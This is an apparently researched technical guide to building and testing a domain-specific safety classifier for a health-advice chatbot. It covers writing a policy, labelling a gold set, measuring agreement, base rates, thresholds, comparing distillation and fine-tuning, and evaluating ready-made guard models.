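# Building a domain-specific safety classifier: distillation, fine-tuning or training from scratch

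## What a safety classifier is, and the two choices behind the three routes

A safety classifier is a model that scores whether a text, such as a user's message or a chatbot's reply, violates a policy. The policy is a written document that defines what counts as a violation in each category, including borderline cases. Operators use safety classifiers to screen forum comments, training text for language models and, increasingly, messages to and from chat assistants. A classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs is a guard model, which many engineers call a "guardrail".

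Several general-purpose guard models are free to download, but a team with a narrower worry, such as dangerous medical advice, may still need its own. To build one, the team must choose where the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come from and where the training labels come from. The three routes people usually describe mix these two choices. Training from scratch and fine-tuning a model already trained on language are options for the weights, while distilling a large model's judgements into a small one is an option for the labels.

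### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model built at Meta that illustrates all the parts of a safety classifier. The model receives a numbered list of categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each; an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's; the conversation; and the format for the answer. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, under criminal planning.

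Other classifiers use much less input. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, receives only a short text without its context, so the same words get the same score in every setting, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a computable function from a pair of texts to 0 or 1. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output on every prompt, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. It is trivial to make a guard sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but difficult to make it both at once. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer.

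Most classifiers give a text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the text is flagged. The models in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) give seven scores, one per category, each with its own threshold (0.5 by default). A text is safe if no score exceeds its threshold. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and it requires no retraining.

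Whether a classifier's score is a probability, and of what, depends on how the model was trained. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had at least ten crowd workers judge each of about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, then trained classifiers on either hard or soft labels. A hard label is the majority's yes or no, so the score estimates the probability that most annotators would call the comment a personal attack. A soft label is the fraction of annotators who said yes, such as 0.7 for seven in ten, so the score estimates the share of people who would call the comment an attack. The classifiers trained on soft labels performed better, even at predicting the majority's verdict.

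Perspective's scores are harder to interpret. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against data that were half toxic and half not. Suppose that nine in ten texts scoring 0.9 in that data are harmful, so the odds are 9 to 1. If the classifier is then used on traffic where one text in 1,000 is harmful, and nothing else changes, the odds become 9 to 999, which means that fewer than one in a hundred texts with that score are harmful.

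Two kinds of network produce these scores. An encoder reads the whole text in one pass and has a few output units, typically one per category. A generative model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its verdict can be a word. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the trained generative models receive an instruction to classify, the user's prompt, and the cue "VERDICT:", in that order, and then complete the line. An operator who wants a number can use the probability of the first token the model generates, as Inan and colleagues do.

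Each kind of network can be adapted to work like the other. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took one of OpenAI's generative GPT models and replaced its final layer, which picks the next word, with eight scoring units. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* does the reverse with an encoder. The encoder is given the line "The request above is" followed by a blank, and the experimenters compare its scores for two candidate words. Both kinds of network usually start as a pretrained model, which has learned general language from a large body of text before being trained on any safety labels.

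### Where it sits

A guard can check the user's message before it reaches the language model, or check the model's reply. Inan and colleagues treat these as two separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard, an open-weight guard family, comes in generative and streaming variants. The streaming variant scores the reply while the model is still writing it.

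A classifier can also run alongside the conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental-health chat system in which a separate classifier checks the user's messages for suicide risk without access to the chat model's internals. The classifier is a cascade in which a fast first model, set to miss as little as possible, passes doubtful messages to a slower language model that filters out false alarms. If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chat model's output more closely for up to five turns, but the conversation can continue. SonderMind (2026), which also works on mental-health AI, distinguishes three responses: no issue, show resources and continue, and block. The effect of a flag therefore depends on a separate rule, and more false alarms are acceptable when a flag shows a banner than when it cuts the user off.

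A classifier that checks replies for medical advice probably has to see the user's question too. "You can stop taking it once you feel better" is harmless about cough syrup and dangerous about an epilepsy drug, and you need the user's question to know which drug it means. However, in tests on Southeast Asian languages, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that a harmful prompt made a guard more likely to call the reply harmful, whether or not it was. If the classifier sees the question, its test set therefore needs to include harmless replies to alarming questions.

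### A health-advice service

We use one invented example throughout. A health-advice chat service sends one million replies a day, and one in 1,000 gives dangerous medical advice. That share is the base rate. Each day, the service sends 1,000 dangerous replies and 999,000 harmless ones.

When harmful replies are rare, a classifier with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a language model's 1,000,000 replies are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 90% (it catches 90% of the harmful replies) and a false-positive rate of 1% (it flags 1% of the harmless ones). It catches 900 harmful replies, misses 100, and flags 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so a doctor reviewing the flags would find about eleven false alarms for every harmful reply.

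The base rate is invented but plausible. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, or one in 2,500, and Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that personal attacks make up around 1% of comments on Wikipedia's talk pages.

### What makes a classifier domain-specific

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe a safety policy they wrote with clinical psychologists for a mental-health service. The policy lists "I want to end it" as an example of suicidal ideation. Typed into a security tool about a suspicious process on a server, the same sentence is a routine request. The policy classes "I'm drowning in work" as safe, along with symptoms of depression and accounts of past trauma, because none of these signals imminent danger. The researchers argue that general-purpose guards react to the presence of a sensitive topic,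 may treat an old or second-hand reference to self-harm as a current intention, and miss early or indirect signs.

The domain also changes how harmful each kind of mistake is. A coding assistant can safely refuse to write malicious code, as Farinhas and colleagues observe, but a mental-health service may do harm by refusing to keep talking. This seems to me the stronger half of their argument, because a longer policy would not solve this problem.

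For the health-advice service, the mismatch begins with the list of categories. Llama Guard's original six cover violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. None covers bad medical advice. Later versions follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, which includes a category for specialised advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues extended that category to cover medical, legal and financial advice together, but it is still much less specific than a rule about doses and drug interactions.

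The classifier in ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, a joint release by an open-source safety organisation and a Canadian research institute, is at the narrow end of the range. It checks only a chatbot's replies, one at a time, and only for encouragement of suicide or self-harm or instructions for either. Of the existing systems, it is the closest to what the health-advice service needs.

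### From comment filters to guard models

Safety classifiers grew out of comment moderation. Wulczyn and colleagues trained simple models on short runs of characters and used them to score 63 million Wikipedia comments. Perspective API, which came out of that collaboration, opened in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Researchers then moved to pretrained networks, including toxicity classifiers fine-tuned from encoders such as BERT. By 2022 Perspective ran on a single multilingual, character-level model, which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). When chat assistants arrived, Inan and colleagues objected that these moderation tools did not separate the user's risk from the assistant's, enforced one fixed policy, relied on small models, and were available only through an API, and that customers could not retrain them.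 Llama Guard, released in December 2023, used a language model instead. Others followed, and *TRACE* (2026) lists ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma-2, WildGuard, built on Mistral, and NemotronGuard, built on Llama-3.1. *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls this approach dominant. Perspective will stay in service only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Small encoders have come back for narrow jobs. Mila's, for example, is a fine-tuned BERT that runs on an ordinary CPU.

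### Two choices, not three routes

A new classifier can start from random weights, a pretrained model, or an existing guard model. Its training labels can come from people, from the way someone made or collected the texts, or from a larger model. That gives nine combinations.

| Starting weights | Labels from people | Labels by construction | Labels from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Wulczyn and colleagues: Wikipedia attack classifier | | da Cruz Filho and colleagues: two small networks |
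| Pretrained model | Inan and colleagues: Llama Guard; Markov and colleagues: OpenAI's moderation model | ROOST: Mila's guardrail (probably) | da Cruz Filho and colleagues: two encoders and a small generative model |
| Existing guard model | | | Farinhas and colleagues: MindGuard |

In the middle column, the label comes from how the text was collected or written. Some collections contain only harmful requests, so every text in them is already labelled. Other texts are written to order. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite real posts about distress into safe, borderline and unsafe versions. Mila's guardrail probably belongs here too, because its makers generated the training data from prompts, which they published. The label on a text written to order can be wrong, because the writer may not have produced what was asked for.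 Markov and colleagues generated twice as many of these texts as they had labelled examples, added them to the training set, and got a worse model. But they already had plenty of good labels, and a team with none might get better results.

Real systems can also fall into more than one column. OpenAI trained its moderation model on human labels and synthetic examples, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues overruled their labelling model when it marked texts as safe that were harmful by construction.

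The blank cells are combinations that none of these systems uses. The bottom left one, fine-tuning an existing guard on replies that doctors have labelled, looks attractive for the health-advice service. Inan and colleagues offer Llama Guard for further fine-tuning on other guidelines.

### What "distilled" usually means

In distillation, one model (the teacher) supplies the training targets and another (the student) learns to reproduce them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters (weights), to label roughly 97,000 prompts, and trained six students on the result. Three of the students started from pretrained models, so training them was ordinary fine-tuning, with labels from a model instead of human annotators. Farinhas and colleagues similarly used GLM-4.6, a large general model, to label their synthetic conversations by majority over five runs, and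 trained an existing guard on the results. They call this fine-tuning. Most classifiers called "distilled" seem to be of this kind, so a team that compares "distillation" with "fine-tuning" may well be comparing two sources of labels for the same kind of training.

Distilling a frontier model's general abilities, unlike distilling a classifier, means training the student on long answers across many subjects so that it writes, reasons or programs somewhat as the teacher does. A classifier gets much less information from its teacher. In the data of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, nearly every prompt ends up with one of eight labels, safe or one of seven categories. Each label carries at most three bits of information, so the labels for all 97,000 prompts come to about 36 kilobytes. A student may learn from them which replies to flag, but any ability to write a decent paragraph comes from its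 own pretraining.

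## Writing the policy and building the test set first

A team needs a test set before it chooses a route, because without one it cannot compare the routes. Developers of ready-made guards publish scores, but they measured them on different texts under different policies, and a newly trained model has no scores. The team therefore needs a gold set, a collection of texts that people have labelled under the team's own policy without seeing the output of any model under test or any model that supplies training labels. It can then run every candidate on these texts, including the existing guards, one of which may be good enough.

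Da Cruz Filho and colleagues needed their gold set before they trained anything, because they used it to pick the teacher. They chose Llama Guard 3 8B, which had the highest macro-F1 of the candidates, at 0.517. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is its unweighted average over the categories. They did not use the teacher to label the gold set. If they had, the teacher would have scored 1.0 against its own labels, instead of the 0.556 it got on the main part of the independent set. A student that copied the teacher's mistakes would also have outscored one that avoided them.

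Labels from a panel of other models cause a milder version of this problem. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, takes its labels from a majority vote of five large models, and human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time on average. A classifier that matched the humans perfectly would therefore score only about 82% on the benchmark, and a worse classifier with the same biases as the five models could beat it.

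### Writing the policy

A first draft for the health-advice service might read "flag replies that give dangerous medical advice". Two doctors could accept that sentence and still label replies differently. Is a reply dangerous if it gives sound advice on heartburn but doesn't mention that crushing chest pain needs an ambulance? What if it recommends ibuprofen, which is fine for most people, to someone who hasn't said whether they have kidney disease? What if it is correct but contradicts the user's own doctor? The policy needs a written answer to each question, with an example of a reply to flag and a similar one to allow.

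Public datasets rarely supply such answers. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two popular collections of prompts and replies, label items only "safe" or "unsafe" and give no detailed guidelines, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). When that paper used language models as annotators, they often disagreed about the BeaverTails replies.

The easiest way to find the gaps is to run a small pilot. The annotation team in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) started with about 50 texts, answered the annotators' questions and revised the guidelines before any formal labelling. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, each clinician rated five training transcripts and received individual feedback before rating the real ones. After the pilot, two or more experts independently label a larger sample, and the team reads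 every text they labelled differently.

Those differences often come from faults in the policy. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes two raters who labelled messages to a mental-health chatbot. On one of the policy's four checks, all their pilot disagreements came from two unclear definitions, which one clinician later clarified in writing. More labelling under the old wording would have produced more of the same disagreements.

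The researchers used the more experienced rater's labels as the reference, then repeated their analysis with the other rater's labels. This raised the number of messages that counted as a crisis from 18 to 26 of the 94. A classifier that caught only the 18 messages labelled by the more experienced rater would have had perfect recall on that rater's labels, but would have missed at least eight of the messages the other rater labelled a crisis. Keeping both sets takes no extra labelling, so any team with two labellers should do it.

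Annotators still disagree on some texts even with a good policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and at first disagreed on 31 randomly chosen posts. They resolved 21 by discussion, which also improved the guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other ten. Under the improved guidelines, the two still disagreed on 163 posts from the subset that Bluesky had moderated and 120 from a "near-moderated" subset, but on none from the safe subset. A gold set of easy texts will therefore show excellent agreement but reveal little about the policy.

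A model can help find vague wording in a policy. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model that labels content under whatever policy it receives, used an AI moderation tool to label the same texts twice and manually reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed. It aimed for policies with an agreement of at least 0.9. This saves a lot of reading, but nobody sees a text that the tool mislabels the same way twice. The method therefore suits drafting the policy better than labelling the gold set.

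### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors each label 200 replies. Each marks 20 as dangerous, but only 12 of these are the same replies. The doctors agree on those 12 and on 172 harmless ones, which is 92% of the total. However, two people who each marked a random tenth of the replies would agree on 82%: both would say "dangerous" for 1% and "harmless" for 81%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

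kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.56 is a better measure of the doctors' agreement than the raw 92%, because they agreed on only 12 of the 28 replies that at least one of them called dangerous. If each had marked half the replies as dangerous and they had still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

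Real figures show the same effect. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares a language model's labels with human labels on two datasets. Raw agreement was 91.9% on the first dataset and 93.0% on the second, but kappa fell from 0.838 to 0.766. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 50% on the first dataset and 70% on the second, where one label was much more common than the other.

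Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters and uses the same formula. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave a text the same label, averaged over all texts. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. The three annotators in *CourtGuard* (2026) were unanimous on 92% of one set of 100 replies, but their kappa was only 0.527. On another set, they were unanimous on 83% and their kappa was 0.773. If all three labelled every reply, one label made up about 94% of the labels in the first set, so the annotators would have agreed on most replies by chance.

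The team should draw the sample for this exercise from replies to questions about doses, drug combinations and alarming symptoms. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 would usually contain no dangerous replies. Both doctors would then mark everything harmless, and kappa would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Experts can also divide up some of the labelling. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), all five raters labelled the conversations of 60 simulated or recorded profiles, and a changing group of three labelled those of each remaining profile. The 60 shared profiles were enough to estimate agreement among all five raters.

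### Freezing the test

Once the wording is settled, the doctors relabel any text that the changes could affect, and the team splits the gold set into a development set and a test set. It uses the development set to choose training settings and thresholds, and holds back the test set until the final comparison.

Choosing settings by their test-set scores inflates the result, even if nobody trains on the test set. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* first searched for the best value of one training setting by scoring each candidate on its test set. The best values seemed to gain between 1.04 and 1.34 percentage points, but the paper calculated that picking the luckiest candidate could produce a gain of 1.03 points by itself. It then moved the search to separate data. A team comparing three routes, with a dozen settings for each, has far more chances to pick a setting that scored well by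 luck.

A later change to the policy means a new version of the test, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### What the test should contain

The test set needs separate parts, or slices, each with its own score, because a team can't answer all its questions with one undivided set of texts.

| Slice | Example for the health-advice service | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful replies | "You missed a warfarin tablet, so take two tomorrow" | Recall on plain cases |
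| Disguised or unfamiliar harm | The same advice in slang, in another language, or in the middle of a long and sensible reply | Whether recall holds up when the wording changes |
| Harmless replies that look harmful | A correct account of what a paracetamol overdose does to the liver and when to call an ambulance | False alarms on difficult texts |
| Real traffic | A random sample of the service's own replies | False alarms in ordinary use, and the base rate |

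Teams building a test set most often lack harmless texts. The public benchmarks that da Cruz Filho and colleagues collected contained only harmful prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have had perfect recall on them and no recorded false alarms. The researchers had to add 600 harmless prompts, chosen mainly because they looked like violations. Test sets need such prompts. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, classifiers with 78–85% balanced accuracy (the average of recall on harmful texts and on harmless ones) on familiar prompts still flagged 27–66% of harmless lookalikes.

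A classifier can also get high accuracy on real traffic without catching any toxic prompts. In ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, 7.3% are toxic, so labeling every prompt safe gives 92.7% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

### Keeping the training data out of the test

Leakage occurs when the test set contains texts from the training data, or close copies of them. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset with official training and test sets, has this problem. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that 219 of its 1,964 test rows share a prompt with the training data. In 34 of these, the two copies have different labels, so a model that had memorised the training label would get the test row wrong. Removing the overlap, along with prompts that the publisher had blanked out, left 1,709 rows.

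Exact copies are easy to remove. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues put each prompt into a standard form and computed a hash (a short code that is the same for identical texts). When a prompt's hash appeared in both the training and test sets, they deleted the training copy, which left the test set intact. To find texts that differ by a few words, they included an optional second pass with MinHash, which breaks each text into short overlapping pieces and compares small fingerprints of them. They also inspected any part of the data that lost more than 1% of its rows.

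Neither method reliably catches a paraphrase. Suppose the health-advice team collects 20 replies to "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?", most of them dangerous, and splits them at random. The classifier may learn from the training replies that anything about ibuprofen and warfarin is dangerous, and then do well on the test replies without having learnt to tell dangerous advice from safe advice. To prevent this, the team should split by source question, keeping all replies to a question and its rewordings on the same side. Synthetic variations on one doctor's example should also stay together, since 50 of them will be very similar. The team should make the split before generating the variations, or it will lose track of which belong together.

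### False alarms at a low base rate

In the health-advice example, 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gave a precision of only 8.3%. In general,

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When harm is rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false alarms and raise precision to 47%.

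For the same reason, precision on a test set is almost useless for predicting precision in use. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested a small generative student on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. Its precision was 99.4%, and the paper concludes that almost nothing it blocks is harmless. But it caught 70.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones. If one text in 1,000 were harmful, those rates would give a precision under 2%. Ordinary harmless traffic would trigger fewer false alarms than the harmless lookalikes in the test, so real precision would be higher, but a team couldn't estimate it from the 99.4%. A team should take recall and the false-positive rate from its test and calculate precision using its own base rate.

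### How many texts the test needs

A classifier that flags none of the n harmless texts in a test could still have a true false-positive rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n independent texts is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% once np is above about 3. So with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 90% recall | Harmless texts needed to show a lower rate, if none is flagged |
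|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 30,000 |

A single false alarm raises the required number of texts from 3,000 to about 4,700. The rule also assumes that the texts are a random sample of the population the claim covers. Three thousand replies to 100 questions are equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent texts, and a test on 3,000 lookalikes can only bound the false-alarm rate on lookalikes.

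Misses are harder to measure. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians read a random 600 of 20,000 conversations from the mental-health service Ash, looking for at-risk users whom the whole system had failed. The paper reports the result as a rule-of-three bound, which for 600 conversations is 0.5%. That is a share of all conversations, so it allows for up to 100 failures in the 20,000. If only 1% of conversations involved such a risk, the system could have missed half of them and still been within the bound.

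The health-advice service is worse off. Of the roughly 989,000 replies its classifier doesn't flag each day, 100 are dangerous, so a doctor who read 3,000 of them would probably find none. The team has to measure recall on dangerous replies it has deliberately collected or written, even though real ones may differ. With 200 such replies and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about four points. With 18, as in the mental-health test above, each miss moves recall by more than five points.

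### Calibration and the threshold

A classifier is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the replies that score 0.8 are dangerous. To check this, the team groups the replies in the development set into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that the doctors labelled dangerous. If the two differ, the team can fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed shares. As long as the curve always rises, the replies stay in the same order.

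A test set with too many harmful texts upsets calibration, as the Perspective example showed, and so can useful training techniques such as weighting rare categories more heavily. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had few examples of some categories, so they multiplied the penalty for missing them by up to 12. In a model that fits its training data well, a weight of 12 turns a true probability p into a score of 12p / (12p + 1 − p). A text with a 10% chance of being harmful then scores 0.57, and a threshold of 0.5 flags everything with a chance above 1 in 13. That may be a sensible threshold for a rare harm, but a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that the text is more likely than not to be harmful.

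With calibrated scores, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Flagging a reply is worthwhile when the probability of danger times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of harmlessness times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is therefore

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a doctor's check of a harmless reply costs $5 and a missed dangerous reply does $495 of harm on average, the threshold is 0.01.

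Doctors can help choose a threshold without putting a price on a missed dangerous reply, which few would want to do. Suppose one threshold gives 90% recall with a 1% false-positive rate, and a higher one gives 80% recall with a 0.1% rate. The higher threshold misses 100 more dangerous replies a day but raises 8,991 fewer false alarms. A doctor can choose between them by judging whether one miss is worse than about 90 false alarms.

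Staffing may determine the threshold before other considerations do. At two minutes a flag, the lower threshold requires 363 hours of reading a day and the higher one 60. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians began in September by reading every conversation that a language model had flagged in at least one of four runs. They couldn't keep up, so for the December batch they read only conversations flagged in at least three.

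In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time instead of causing a refused answer, so the first stage's threshold can be much lower. Anthropic uses a cascade to catch attempts to get round the safeguards on its Claude models.

Whichever method it uses, the team needs harmless texts in the development set when it chooses a threshold. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had none in theirs, so they left every threshold at 0.5. Tuning would have lowered the thresholds to catch more harm, and they could not have measured the extra false alarms on that set.

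### A test without shared data: the nuclear-risk classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The two couldn't share the material normally used to build a gold set, because some of what the NNSA's experts knew about dangerous conversations was classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy.

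The policy came out of earlier testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff had been trying since April 2024 to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, they gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it.

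To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

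The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, passed the other 5.2% as benign, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the 5.2% as harmless prompts flagged as harmful, and later corrected this.

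The test was too small to support that. Anthropic doesn't give the number of harmless prompts, but the three percentages are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If the test had a little over 300 prompts, about 80 to 90 were harmless. By the rule of three, no false alarms among 80 or 90 texts shows only that the false-positive rate is below roughly 3.5%. A true rate of 3% would be consistent with the result and produce 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations of the same kind. The recall figure is more reliable. With about 220 harmful prompts, the true value probably lies between 91% and 97% for prompts like these.

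The procedure also differs from a frozen gold set in ways that tend to inflate the classifier's scores. The NNSA's staff checked the classifier's answers against expected labels instead of labelling the prompts blind, and Anthropic revised the classifier between rounds. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures come from prompts it had not used in those revisions.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations, it did raise false alarms, flagging some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team (staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses), who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well overall but gives no rates for real traffic.

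Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a different objection, that the classifier is unnecessary if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Even a perfect test of the classifier couldn't settle that, because it depends on what information Claude has.

A health-advice service that can't show its users' messages to outside doctors could use the same method. The doctors would write example questions and replies, and the team would generate variations on them. The doctors should then label the variations without seeing any scores. The team should hold out part of the set before the first revision and add a few thousand harmless replies, which are easy to collect when 999 in every 1,000 are harmless. Staff who already have access to the real messages would have to label the traffic slice.

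## Testing ready-made classifiers before training one

Any model the team trains has to beat the best existing model on the gold set. For a narrow policy, the most promising candidates are models that take the policy as input at run time, because they need no training labels. A team that runs its own chat model can also try a probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers the chat model computes internally.

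### Prompting a general model

The simplest baseline is to give a large general model the policy and the reply, ask for a verdict, and extract the verdict from the answer with a short program. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Google's Gemini models this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement over their first, so rewording a prompt may gain little once the rule is clear.

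### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with extra training for this job. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded for matching the judgements of human experts (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

The operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, and the text to classify in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as a bare 0 or 1, or a category code with a short justification.

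OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually". The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, works best. The health-advice team's policy would probably be longer because it includes rulings on chest pain, kidney disease and contradicting the user's doctor. The team could split it into several short policies and run each separately, since OpenAI found that putting several in one prompt reduced accuracy somewhat.

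The model outputs a label, so the team has no threshold to lower when it wants more recall. The guide's sample output includes a confidence field, but the model fills it with a word such as "high". The team could instead run the model several times on each reply and count the flags, at several times the cost.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the extra training raised the smaller model's F1 from the general model's 78.7% to 82.9% on the test set that Markov and colleagues published in 2022, and from 75.9% to 79.9% on ToxicChat. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was no better than the smaller one on either set. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 79.8% and 81.0% on the same two sets when prompted with the policy, and a current frontier model may do better.

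OpenAI also gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels on all of them. The larger model got 46.3% right, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 43.2%. This measure is strict enough that a model can score low even if it is usually right on each policy. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%.

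### When OpenAI recommends training a classifier instead

OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for "more complex risks". The user guide says that a classifier trained on only thousands of such examples "will likely perform better". Neither document gives figures for the comparison.

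The launch post recommends the policy-reading model when harms are new or changing, when a team has too few examples, when good explanations matter more than speed, and when a domain is too nuanced for small classifiers. The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the advice about complex risks. Dangerous medical advice is both complex and nuanced, so OpenAI's guidance supports either choice, and the health-advice team has to decide by testing.

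The number of examples is a more useful guide. A doctor would need about 670 hours to label 20,000 replies at two minutes each, and only about 20 replies in a random sample of that size would be dangerous. A team without labels therefore has good reason to try a model that reads a written policy first.

### Shieldstral

The French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard, and gives a numerical score without written reasoning. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an input with three fields. "Instruct" sets the context and how strict to be, "Query" asks one yes-or-no question, and "Document" holds the text or image. For the health-advice service, the query might be "Does this reply recommend a dose or drug combination that could seriously harm the user?"

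The model computes a number for every token it could produce next, called a logit. The classifier uses only the logits for "yes" and "no":

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", the score is 0.88. If the logits are equal, the score is 0.5, which is also the default threshold. A policy with four kinds of violation becomes four questions, and the team can flag a reply if any score exceeds its threshold.

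The researchers put about 54.1 million training examples into this format: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.5 million involving images, and 4.4 million synthetic texts. The public datasets differed in their categories and strictness, so the researchers wrote instructions to match each one. They also used a language model to check the labels and dropped the examples where its result differed from the label.

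A model trained on ordinary safety data can ignore the question and answer "yes" to anything unpleasant. The researchers countered this with contrast examples, which pair the same text with different questions. In one example, a message encourages someone to burn down a house while people are asleep inside. The right answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to one about a neighbouring category the message doesn't violate. For the synthetic examples, a language model rewrote harmless texts to violate one category but not its neighbour, and wrote both questions.

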